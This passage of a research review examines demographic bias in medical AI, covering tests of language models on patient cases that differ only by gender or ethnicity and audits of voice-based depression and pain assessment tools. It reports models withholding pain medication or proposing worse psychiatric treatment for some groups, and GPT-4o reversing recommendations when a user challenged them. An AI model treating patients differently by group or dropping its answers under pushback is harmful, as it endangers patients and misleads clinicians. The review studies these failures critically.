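The annotators largely agreed on which patients were darker than others, but often disagreed about the number to assign. Agreement between pairs of annotators on the Fitzpatrick scale ranged from 0.29 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They also tended to choose the middle of the scale, rating dark patients as lighter and light patients as darker than the patients rated themselves. Researchers who used such ratings to divide patients into light and dark groups would put some people in the wrong group and probably underestimate any gap in detection. An instrument that measures the light reflected by skin would avoid the problem, but it only works when the patient is present, so researchers can't use it to measure skin colour from old videos.

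## Language models given descriptions that differ only in gender or ethnicity

Researchers can test a language model for prejudice much as they test people, by giving it the same written description of a patient and changing only the stated or implied gender or ethnicity. If its answers vary more across these versions than they do when one unchanged description is repeated, the change in gender or ethnicity caused the difference.

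Logé, Dadey and colleagues (2021), in *Q-Pain*, ran the first test of this kind on pain treatment. One of their cases, shortened and filled in for two patients, reads:

- Keisha is a 62-year-old Black woman who has had lung cancer. Her lower back began to hurt suddenly while she was cooking breakfast, and ibuprofen has not helped.
- Bradley is a 62-year-old White man who has had lung cancer. His lower back began to hurt suddenly while he was cooking breakfast, and ibuprofen has not helped.

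In both versions, a scan shows that the cancer has spread and that a vertebra is broken. The model has to answer whether it would offer the patient hydromorphone, an opioid, and if so, whether the dose would be low or high. A clinician wrote 50 cases in which pain relief is appropriate, ten for each of five kinds of pain, so any refusal is an error. The team ran each case with four ethnicities and two genders, which made 400 prompts. First names changed along with ethnicity and gender, so the test can't show which of these cues a model responded to.

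### Pain treatment and pain ratings

Logé and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, assigned to the answer "No":

| Patients | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 26.6% | 25.4% |
| Hispanic | 26.4% | 25.0% |
| Asian | 26.2% | 25.5% |
| White | 25.3% | 24.8% |

The order matches human prejudice, with Black women worst off and White men best off. The gap between those two groups is 1.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 2.8, widened to allow for 28 comparisons between groups). A program that chose answers at random according to these probabilities would refuse the drug to 18 more Black women than White men in every 1,000 of each. But the team set GPT-3 to give its most probable answer, so it would have treated everyone. The kind of pain affected the probability of refusal more than the patient's stated gender or ethnicity did, with averages of 22.4%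 for chronic cancer pain and 29.1% for acute pain from other causes.

GPT-2, the older model, had a different pattern. It was more likely to refuse Asian men than Hispanic, Black or White men.

Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, gave the same cases to eight newer models, including GPT-4, Google's PaLM-2 and three models trained on medical or scientific text. They found no significant overall difference between the groups in any model. When they compared the groups in pairs, most of the differences involved Hispanic women, but whether these women were more or less likely to be recommended medication depended on the model. Palmyra-Med, a medical model, was more likely to recommend medication for chronic cancer pain to Hispanic women than to four other groups. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend it to them for pain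 after surgery. Meditron, another medical model, was less likely to recommend it to them for three of the five kinds of pain.

Some of these pairwise differences are probably due to chance. Eight models, five kinds of pain and 28 pairs of groups make 1,120 comparisons, and about 56 of them would be significant at the usual 5% level even if no model responded to the labels. The overall test, however, could easily have missed a real effect. It treats the groups as if each had different cases, so the large variation between cases counts as noise. With ten cases for each kind of pain, the test would not detect a gap as small as GPT-3's.

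The choice of model made a much larger difference than the patient's label. PaLM-2 withheld medication from more than 70% of the patients with pain after surgery, and GPT-4 from 2%. Poulain and colleagues also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include step-by-step reasoning. This reduced the differences between groups on average, although GPT-4's grew for chronic cancer pain. Part of the improvement may have come from the models withholding medication less often overall. With these prompts, Gemma, a small Google model, withheld it less than 0.2% of the time, so its rates could hardly differ between groups.

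Pain ratings are closer to an automated detector's output. Deb and Rodman gave GPT-4 and Gemini Pro the two cases that Hoffman and colleagues had used with medical trainees. To simulate each of the 222 trainees, they added the trainee's age, sex and year of training to the prompt. They ran the prompts 25 times. Neither model's ratings differed significantly by the patient's race. Gemini Pro endorsed 24% of the false statements on Hoffman's list, compared with 12% for the trainees and 9% for GPT-4.

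Deb and Rodman report that models, like people, rate Black patients' pain lower when they endorse more of these beliefs. However, their analysis pooled the models with the original trainees, in whom Hoffman had already found the link. The published table has no separate estimate for each model, so the trainees could account for much of the result. The models may also have been imitating the trainee described in the prompt.

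At least one newer model has shown bias against women. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese models and found that Qwen rated women as needing less pain medication than men.

### Depression scores when the prompt states the gender

Spitale, Cheong and Gunes (2024), in *Underneath the Numbers*, used real interviews instead of invented cases. In late 2023 they gave DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC transcripts to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Meta's LLaMA 2 and Google's Bard, and asked for a depression score from 0 to 24. One prompt did not mention gender, another stated it in a separate sentence, and a third included it in the rating scale, for example by describing what a score of 5 to 9 means for "the female participant".

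The published scores allow a reader to work out how many depressed people ChatGPT detected:

| Gender in the prompt | DAIC-WOZ, women | DAIC-WOZ, men | E-DAIC, women | E-DAIC, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 11 of 20 | 5 of 10 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| Separate sentence | 10 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 19 |
| In the rating scale | 8 of 20 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 19 |

In both datasets, ChatGPT detected fewer depressed women when the prompt stated that they were women. A model that had learned that depression is more common in women might instead have detected more. But the numbers are small, and Spitale and colleagues used a setting that makes ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, so chance could explain part of the change.

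They did not swap the labels, for instance by telling the model that a man's transcript came from a woman, so a difference between women and men could reflect what the participants said. The rows of the table can be compared directly because they concern the same people.

Spitale and colleagues concluded that LLaMA 2 was the fairest of the three models, but it was right for only 47% to 61% of people, depending on the dataset and prompt. Their equal opportunity ratios seem to compare balanced accuracy instead of detection rates. For E-DAIC with no gender stated, they give ChatGPT a ratio of 1.27, which looks like a modest advantage for women, but ChatGPT detected six depressed women and no depressed men.

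### Referrals for mental health assessment

Labels have had their largest effects in cases unrelated to mental health. *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases, such as back pain after lifting a heavy box. Each case had one version with no label and 23 with labels for ethnicity, gender identity, sexual orientation, income or housing. The models answered four questions about each version, including whether the patient needed a mental health assessment. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an expanded version of the study, with 1,000 cases, 32 backgrounds and more than 1.7 million answers, appeared in Nature Medicine in 2025.

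In the 2024 version, labels for gay, lesbian, bisexual, transgender and homeless patients made the models recommend an assessment more often, by up to 32 percentage points across all models. No ethnic label raised this rate significantly. The Black label made the models slightly more likely to call a case urgent, by less than 2 points, and to recommend admission to hospital, which is the opposite of the error clinicians make when they overlook Black patients' pain or depression.

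Summaries of the study can obscure this. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models sent Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often to "urgent care, invasive procedures, or mental health assessment". A reader could conclude that labeling a patient as Black had the same effect as the other labels.

Stereotypes may not explain the whole effect of the labels. Omar and colleagues list five cases in which at least five of the nine models began to recommend an assessment once the patient had a label, although two physicians saw no need for one. In four of these cases, the label "heterosexual" was enough to prompt the recommendation. Emergency notes rarely mention that a patient is heterosexual, so the models may have treated any mention of sexual orientation as a sign that psychological matters were relevant. To isolate the effect of a stereotype,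 researchers should compare one label with another, such as gay with heterosexual, as well as with no label.

Omar and colleagues also challenged GPT-4o about 40 cases in which it had recommended an assessment only for the labelled patient, and it withdrew 24 of the recommendations. They take this as a sign that the label had influenced the original answers too much. But chatbots often change their answers when a user questions them, so a fair test would also include challenges to recommendations for patients without a label.

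### Psychiatric diagnosis and treatment

In *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), researchers gave ten psychiatric cases covering five diagnoses to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3. Each case had a version that didn't mention race, one that implied the patient was African American and one that stated it. A clinical psychologist and a social psychologist compared the answers. They found little bias in the diagnoses, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was African American. According to TechTarget, Claude suggested guardianship in depression cases only when they stated the patient's race. NewMes-15 had the most bias and Gemini the least.

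The worse treatment is in the same direction as human prejudice, but the diagnoses did not show the excess of schizophrenia that studies of clinicians have found in Black patients. Equal diagnoses are reassuring only if they are also correct, and *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* cites earlier work in which the accuracy of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini at identifying major depression from written cases ranged from near chance to near perfect.

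The study is small, and its design leaves two other explanations open. The psychologists scored 120 answers, which is the number of combinations of ten cases, three versions and four models, so each model apparently answered each prompt once. Chatbots can propose different treatments when given the same prompt twice, so the differences may reflect that variation rather than an effect of race. The study also had no version with a White patient, so the models may have been reacting to any mention of race.

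### Where the associations come from

These tests give the most direct evidence that bias can enter through a pretrained model. Nobody had trained GPT-3 on observers' pain ratings or GPT-4o on a few hundred interviews, so biased labels or unbalanced samples in such datasets can't explain why the answers changed with the patient's gender or ethnicity. The models must have learned to respond to these details from their original training text or their developers' later adjustments.

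*Artificial Intelligence in mental health and the biases of language based models*, from 2020, measured such associations inside a model by comparing the embeddings of group names with those of psychiatric terms, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The nearest term to "African American" was schizoaffective disorder, at 0.18, which resembles the clinicians' pattern. But the nearest term to "Black" was bipolar disorder, at 0.13, and the nearest to "woman" was alcoholism, at 0.10. These links are weak, and two names for the same group were closest to different diagnoses.

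Newer models can put such generalisations into words. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* includes an answer in which ChatGPT wrote that women tend to report more intense pain and that people of African descent may respond differently to opioids for genetic reasons. Even where a generalisation is true on average, it is a poor reason to change a patient's treatment when the case already describes that patient's pain.

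Giving the same cases to several models changes only the pretrained component. In Omar and colleagues' study, the labels shifted recommendations for mental health assessment by an average of 25 percentage points in Qwen-2-72B and 2 points in Gemma-2-9B. The bias therefore depends on how developers built and trained each model. Meditron and Llama 2 allow a closer comparison, because Meditron is Llama 2 with further training on medical text. Poulain and colleagues report that Meditron disadvantaged Hispanic women, but they describe no such pattern in Llama 2. If this difference held up with more cases, the medical text would be the likely source of the bias.

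Neither newer nor larger models have consistently shown less bias. GPT-3 treated more pairs of groups differently than GPT-2 did. GPT-4 had no significant overall gap on the same pain cases, but Poulain's test was less sensitive than Logé's, so the two results don't establish an improvement. The newer GPT-4o had the second-largest shifts in mental health recommendations among Omar's nine models. The larger Gemma model shifted more than the smaller one (11 points against 2), while the larger Llama model shifted slightly less than the smaller one. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

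### A written label in place of a face or voice

The words "Black woman" in a written case identify the patient's group, but they give a language model no face or voice to misread. Written cases also state symptoms such as severe pain or sleeplessness, which a system that works from recordings has to detect itself. A model that responds the same way whatever the label could therefore still miss more depression in one group's speech. A model that does respond to the label may also do well on transcripts that never mention it. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was most accurate for African American participants when it read real interviews.

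The label matters more directly if a clinic's software adds the patient's recorded race and gender to the prompt along with the transcript. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same real transcripts with the correct gender, the wrong gender and no gender stated, which would add the swap missing from Spitale's design. They could also change only the cues in the conversation, such as "my husband" to "my wife". For voices, they could use software to speak the same transcript with the same timing in typically male and typically female voices, and check whether the depression score changes.

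## Larger samples and tools offered to clinics

In the DAIC-WOZ voice studies, one or two people could create or remove a gender gap. Newer tests of speech software include hundreds or thousands of people, so their results depend less on chance, but most of these tests come from companies that develop the software. The exception, which is also the smallest test, comes from researchers at German and British universities.

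*Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) used 550 telephone interviews with 267 patients who were in hospital for depression or had recently left. Structured diagnostic interviews provided the depression labels, and the software analysed only the voice. It detected depression in 73% of the depressed women's calls and 67% of the depressed men's. Among patients who were no longer depressed, it wrongly flagged 43% of the women's calls and 32% of the men's.

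The detection gap could easily be due to chance. Even if every call came from a different person, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 9 points in the men's favour to 21 in the women's. The evidence for a gap in false alarms is somewhat stronger. Neither gap is a reason for a clinic to prefer the software, since the PHQ-9 had a higher balanced accuracy on the same patients (73% against 66%). Bauer and colleagues report that 98.5% of the patients were German nationals, but give no results by ethnicity.

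### Smartphone recordings from 865 French adults

In *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue* (Riad, Denais and colleagues, 2024), 865 adults used a smartphone app to describe how they felt and how they had been sleeping. The study excluded people who reported a severe psychiatric disorder. The team included staff of Callyope, the company behind the app.

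Riad and colleagues counted people as at risk of depression if they scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the 21-item Beck Depression Inventory (BDI). They used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition network, to turn the recordings into features for a simple classifier, which they trained and tuned on 734 people. When they tested it on the other 131, the AUC was 0.76 for the PHQ-9 and 0.78 for the BDI.

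To measure fairness, they divided the lowest F1 in any group by the F1 for everyone, so 1 is ideal:

| Questionnaire | Test participants at risk | Sex | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 19 | 0.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BDI | 42 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Riad and colleagues describe the results as particularly consistent for sex, with an average ratio of 0.86, but eight of the ten outcomes in that average concern anxiety, insomnia or fatigue. For depression on the PHQ-9, the ratio of 0.61 implies an F1 of about 0.30 for one sex, compared with 0.49 overall. The ratio doesn't show which sex had the lower score, or whether the classifier missed depressed people or flagged healthy ones.

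The zeros may mean little. They show that F1 was 0 in at least one of the four age groups and one of the four education groups. The classifier may have missed every depressed person in those groups, or the groups may have had no depressed people in them. For example, only eight people in the test set had no diploma, and at the average rate just one of them would have been depressed.

Riad and colleagues analysed fairness by sex, age and education, but not ethnicity. They believed theirs was the first study to examine fairness in speech-based mental health assessment, though Bailey and Plumbley had compared women and men on DAIC-WOZ four years earlier.

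### Kintsugi's voice test

Kintsugi, a company in San Francisco, ran a test large enough to measure a gender gap fairly precisely. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which used volunteers recruited through social media in the United States and Canada. Three of the five authors worked for Kintsugi and held equity in it. Kintsugi controlled the data, and the US National Science Foundation funded the research through a grant to the company.

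Volunteers filled in the PHQ-9 and answered the question "How was your day?" for at least 25 seconds. The researchers kept 14,898 of the 85,530 people who enrolled, after removing incomplete, duplicate or fraudulent surveys and unusable recordings. They trained the software on 10,442 people and evaluated it on the other 4,456. The software analysed the sound of the voice, not the words.

The software gave no answer for 920 people whose scores fell between its two thresholds, so a clinician would have to assess them. Among the remaining 3,536, it detected 71.3% of the people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and cleared 73.5% of the others. The table gives the detection rates with 95% confidence intervals, along with false alarm rates and balanced accuracies calculated from the published figures.

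| Group | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0% (71.4–76.5) | 31.1% | 71.5% |
| Men | 59.3% (54.0–64.4) | 16.1% | 71.6% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4% (60.7–73.7) | 22.5% | 72.5% |
| Black | 72.4% (64.0–79.8) | 24.1% | 74.2% |
| Hispanic | 80.3% (72.6–86.6) | 31.4% | 74.5% |
| White | 70.7% (67.7–73.5) | 27.2% | 71.8% |

The gender gap in detection is about 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9 to 20, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The test included roughly 360 depressed men, compared with five in the DAIC-WOZ validation set.

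Mazur and colleagues suggest that the software may have learned too little about men, who made up 27% of the training set. But its balanced accuracy was the same for both genders, so it seems to have distinguished depressed from healthy people about as well among men as among women. It flagged women more often, whether or not they were depressed.

A difference in depression rates between women and men could produce this pattern. In a supplement, Mazur and colleagues list the shares of women and men among the missed cases and false alarms. Together with the error rates, these shares imply that about 48% of the women and 37% of the men were depressed. If the scores follow bell curves, a model that used this difference correctly would have a detection gap of about 15 points, the same as Kintsugi's. A similar calculation gives about 8 points for Bauer's patients, where the actual gap was 6.

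The software was much more likely to miss a depressed man than a depressed woman. A clinician who looked only at the patients it flagged would not notice this, because about 69% of the flagged women and 68% of the flagged men were depressed. A lower threshold for men could raise their detection rate to 74%, but by the same bell-curve estimate it would raise their false alarm rate from 16% to about 28%.

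The ethnic differences were smaller and less certain. The software detected depression slightly more often in Black participants than in White participants, and gave fewer false alarms for Black participants. With about 130 depressed Black participants, the confidence interval for the difference in detection rates runs from about 7 points higher for White participants to 10 points higher for Black participants. The largest gap was 13 points, between Hispanic and Asian participants, but part of it may be due to chance because it is the largest of six comparisons. Hispanic participants also had the most false alarms, which suggests that the software flagged them more readily.

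These results don't contradict the racial gaps that Rai and colleagues found in Facebook posts, since Kintsugi's software ignored language. Mazur and colleagues argue that analysing only the voice avoids the biases of software that interprets words. It may avoid some of them, but the results for men show that voice software can also have a large gender gap. The published breakdown also treats gender and ethnicity separately, so the average for all Black participants could hide a low detection rate among Black men, for example.

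Kintsugi no longer sells the software. In an undated statement, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, its founder, Chang, announced that the company was ending commercial operations and releasing its core work as open source. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market*, a February 2026 article by the consultancy Innolitics, reports that Kintsugi never filed its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. But Kintsugi's slides on the FDA's website mention a study "in its FDA De Novo submission". De Novo is the FDA's route for a new type of device. The accounts conflict about the filing, and none clearly states that the FDA authorised the software.

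The open-source release makes independent checks for bias easier. In *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)*, the documentation for a later version of the software, Abramenko, Stein and Vaz warn of possible bias related to language, accent or demographic group. They give no results by group, but the company released the model's scores for its validation and test data, along with questionnaire results and demographic details. Other researchers can use these to calculate each group's detection and false alarm rates at different thresholds, but they can't check the recordings, which remain private.

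### Two other company tests

Software from thymia, a company in London, also ranked women and men about equally well, but its error rates differed between them. *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 30,135 people reading aloud and talking about their recent mood. Five of the six authors worked for thymia. The software used both voice and words, and the depression comparison covered 1,489 people whose recordings were not used in training.

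The AUC was 0.838 for women and 0.828 for men, so the software was not simply using gender to tell depressed from healthy people. However, on a combined measure of detection and false alarms, the sexes differed by 11 points for depression and 25 points for anxiety. Women had the higher detection rate for anxiety, but Norbury and colleagues do not say which sex had the higher rate for depression.

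The ethnic gap on the same measure was only 2 points, and the AUC was 0.850 for White participants and 0.840 for everyone else. But the second group combined 404 people of different ethnicities, which can hide gaps in opposite directions. Among Mazur's participants, detection rates for the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups ranged from 67% to 80%, but the rate for the three groups combined would have been about 72%, within 2 points of the rate for White participants.

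*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of software on real calls between an American health insurer and its members. The researchers worked for Ellipsis Health, which developed the software, and Highmark Health, which supplied the calls. They analysed 2,007 calls after removing the part in which a case manager read out the PHQ-9. In the final test of 671 calls, the software appeared to perform equally well for women and men, with an AUC of 0.81 for each, but the figures are doubtful.

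The AUC was also exactly 0.81 for every age group, type of call and level of social disadvantage, 11 subgroups in all. The smallest had only 51 people, so chance should have produced some variation. The subgroup tables may repeat the overall result by mistake. Other measures did vary. The average error in the predicted PHQ-8 score was 3.95 points for women and 4.29 for men. This difference is small and doesn't show whether the software missed depression more often in women or in men. Karlin and colleagues had no data on race or ethnicity.

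### PainChek

PainChek is an Australian app for assessing pain in people who cannot describe it, mainly nursing home residents with dementia. *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients* explains the procedure. The app scans the face for three seconds and checks for nine movements. A member of staff then looks for 33 other signs, such as changes in the person's voice, movement or behaviour, and enters them in the app. Each sign present adds a point. A total of 0 to 6 means no pain, 7 to 11 mild pain, 12 to 15 moderate pain and 16 or more severe pain.

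Most of the score therefore depends on human judgement, and prejudice could affect it even if the camera worked equally well on everyone. An error in the face scan can also change the result. If a resident shows five of the facial movements and three other signs, the total is 8, or mild pain. If the software misses two of the movements, the total falls to 6 and the app reports no pain. Other programs have missed dark-skinned faces more often than light-skinned ones, but it is unclear whether PainChek's software does too.

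The validation studies were small. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) used 302 pairs of assessments from 22 people. The American study, *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025), assessed 103 nursing home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two of its five authors, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeff Hughes, worked for PainChek and had also co-written the British study.

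Both teams compared the app with the Abbey Pain Scale, which also relies on an observer. In the American study, agreement ranged from 69% for mild pain to 93% for no pain. This agreement can't rule out prejudice, because observers who overlook signs of pain in Black residents could give them low scores on both scales.

PainChek states that its app performed consistently across gender, race and ethnicity in the American study, but it gives no figures for any group, and a published breakdown is hard to find. Even with a breakdown, the study's 103 residents would be too few for a precise comparison. For example, if 26 residents were Black and the two scales agreed for 21 of them, the agreement rate would be 81%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 62% to 91%.

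Years before the app reached the American market, Prkachin and Hammal warned in *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* (2021) that developers of automated pain detection could promise too much and build existing biases into their products. They called for carefully labelled recordings from a range of settings.

PainChek's records could provide a much larger test. *Pain in people with dementia* describes a database of 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 nursing home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom between 2018 and 2023. If the records include gender and ethnicity, researchers could compare the face scores of residents who got the same score from staff on the other 33 signs. A lower average face score in one group would be a reason to check the software against certified coders. It would not prove an error, since that group might show less pain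 on the face or staff might score the group's other signs differently.

### What the FDA requires

In October 2025, the FDA (2025) authorised PainChek for nursing home residents with moderate to severe dementia who cannot speak for themselves. Only trained healthcare staff may use it, and they must consider its score alongside other clinical information. PainChek already had regulatory clearance in Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, as well as the CE mark needed to sell it in the European Union.

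The FDA's order also sets conditions for later products of the same type. Manufacturers must test the software's accuracy and consistency on the kind of patients it is meant for. The labelling must describe the people in the clinical tests and those whose data trained the software. It must also name any groups for whom the product may work less well or has not been validated.

The order doesn't explicitly require separate results for women and men or for each ethnic group, and it doesn't limit how much those results can differ. It also doesn't define how many members of a group a manufacturer must test before calling the product validated for that group. A manufacturer might therefore meet the labelling conditions by reporting that 15% of the test patients were Black, without publishing how often the software missed their pain. A clinic would then struggle to meet its duty under the 2024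 federal rule to look for and reduce the risk of discrimination, because it couldn't tell from the number of Black patients tested how accurate the software was for them.
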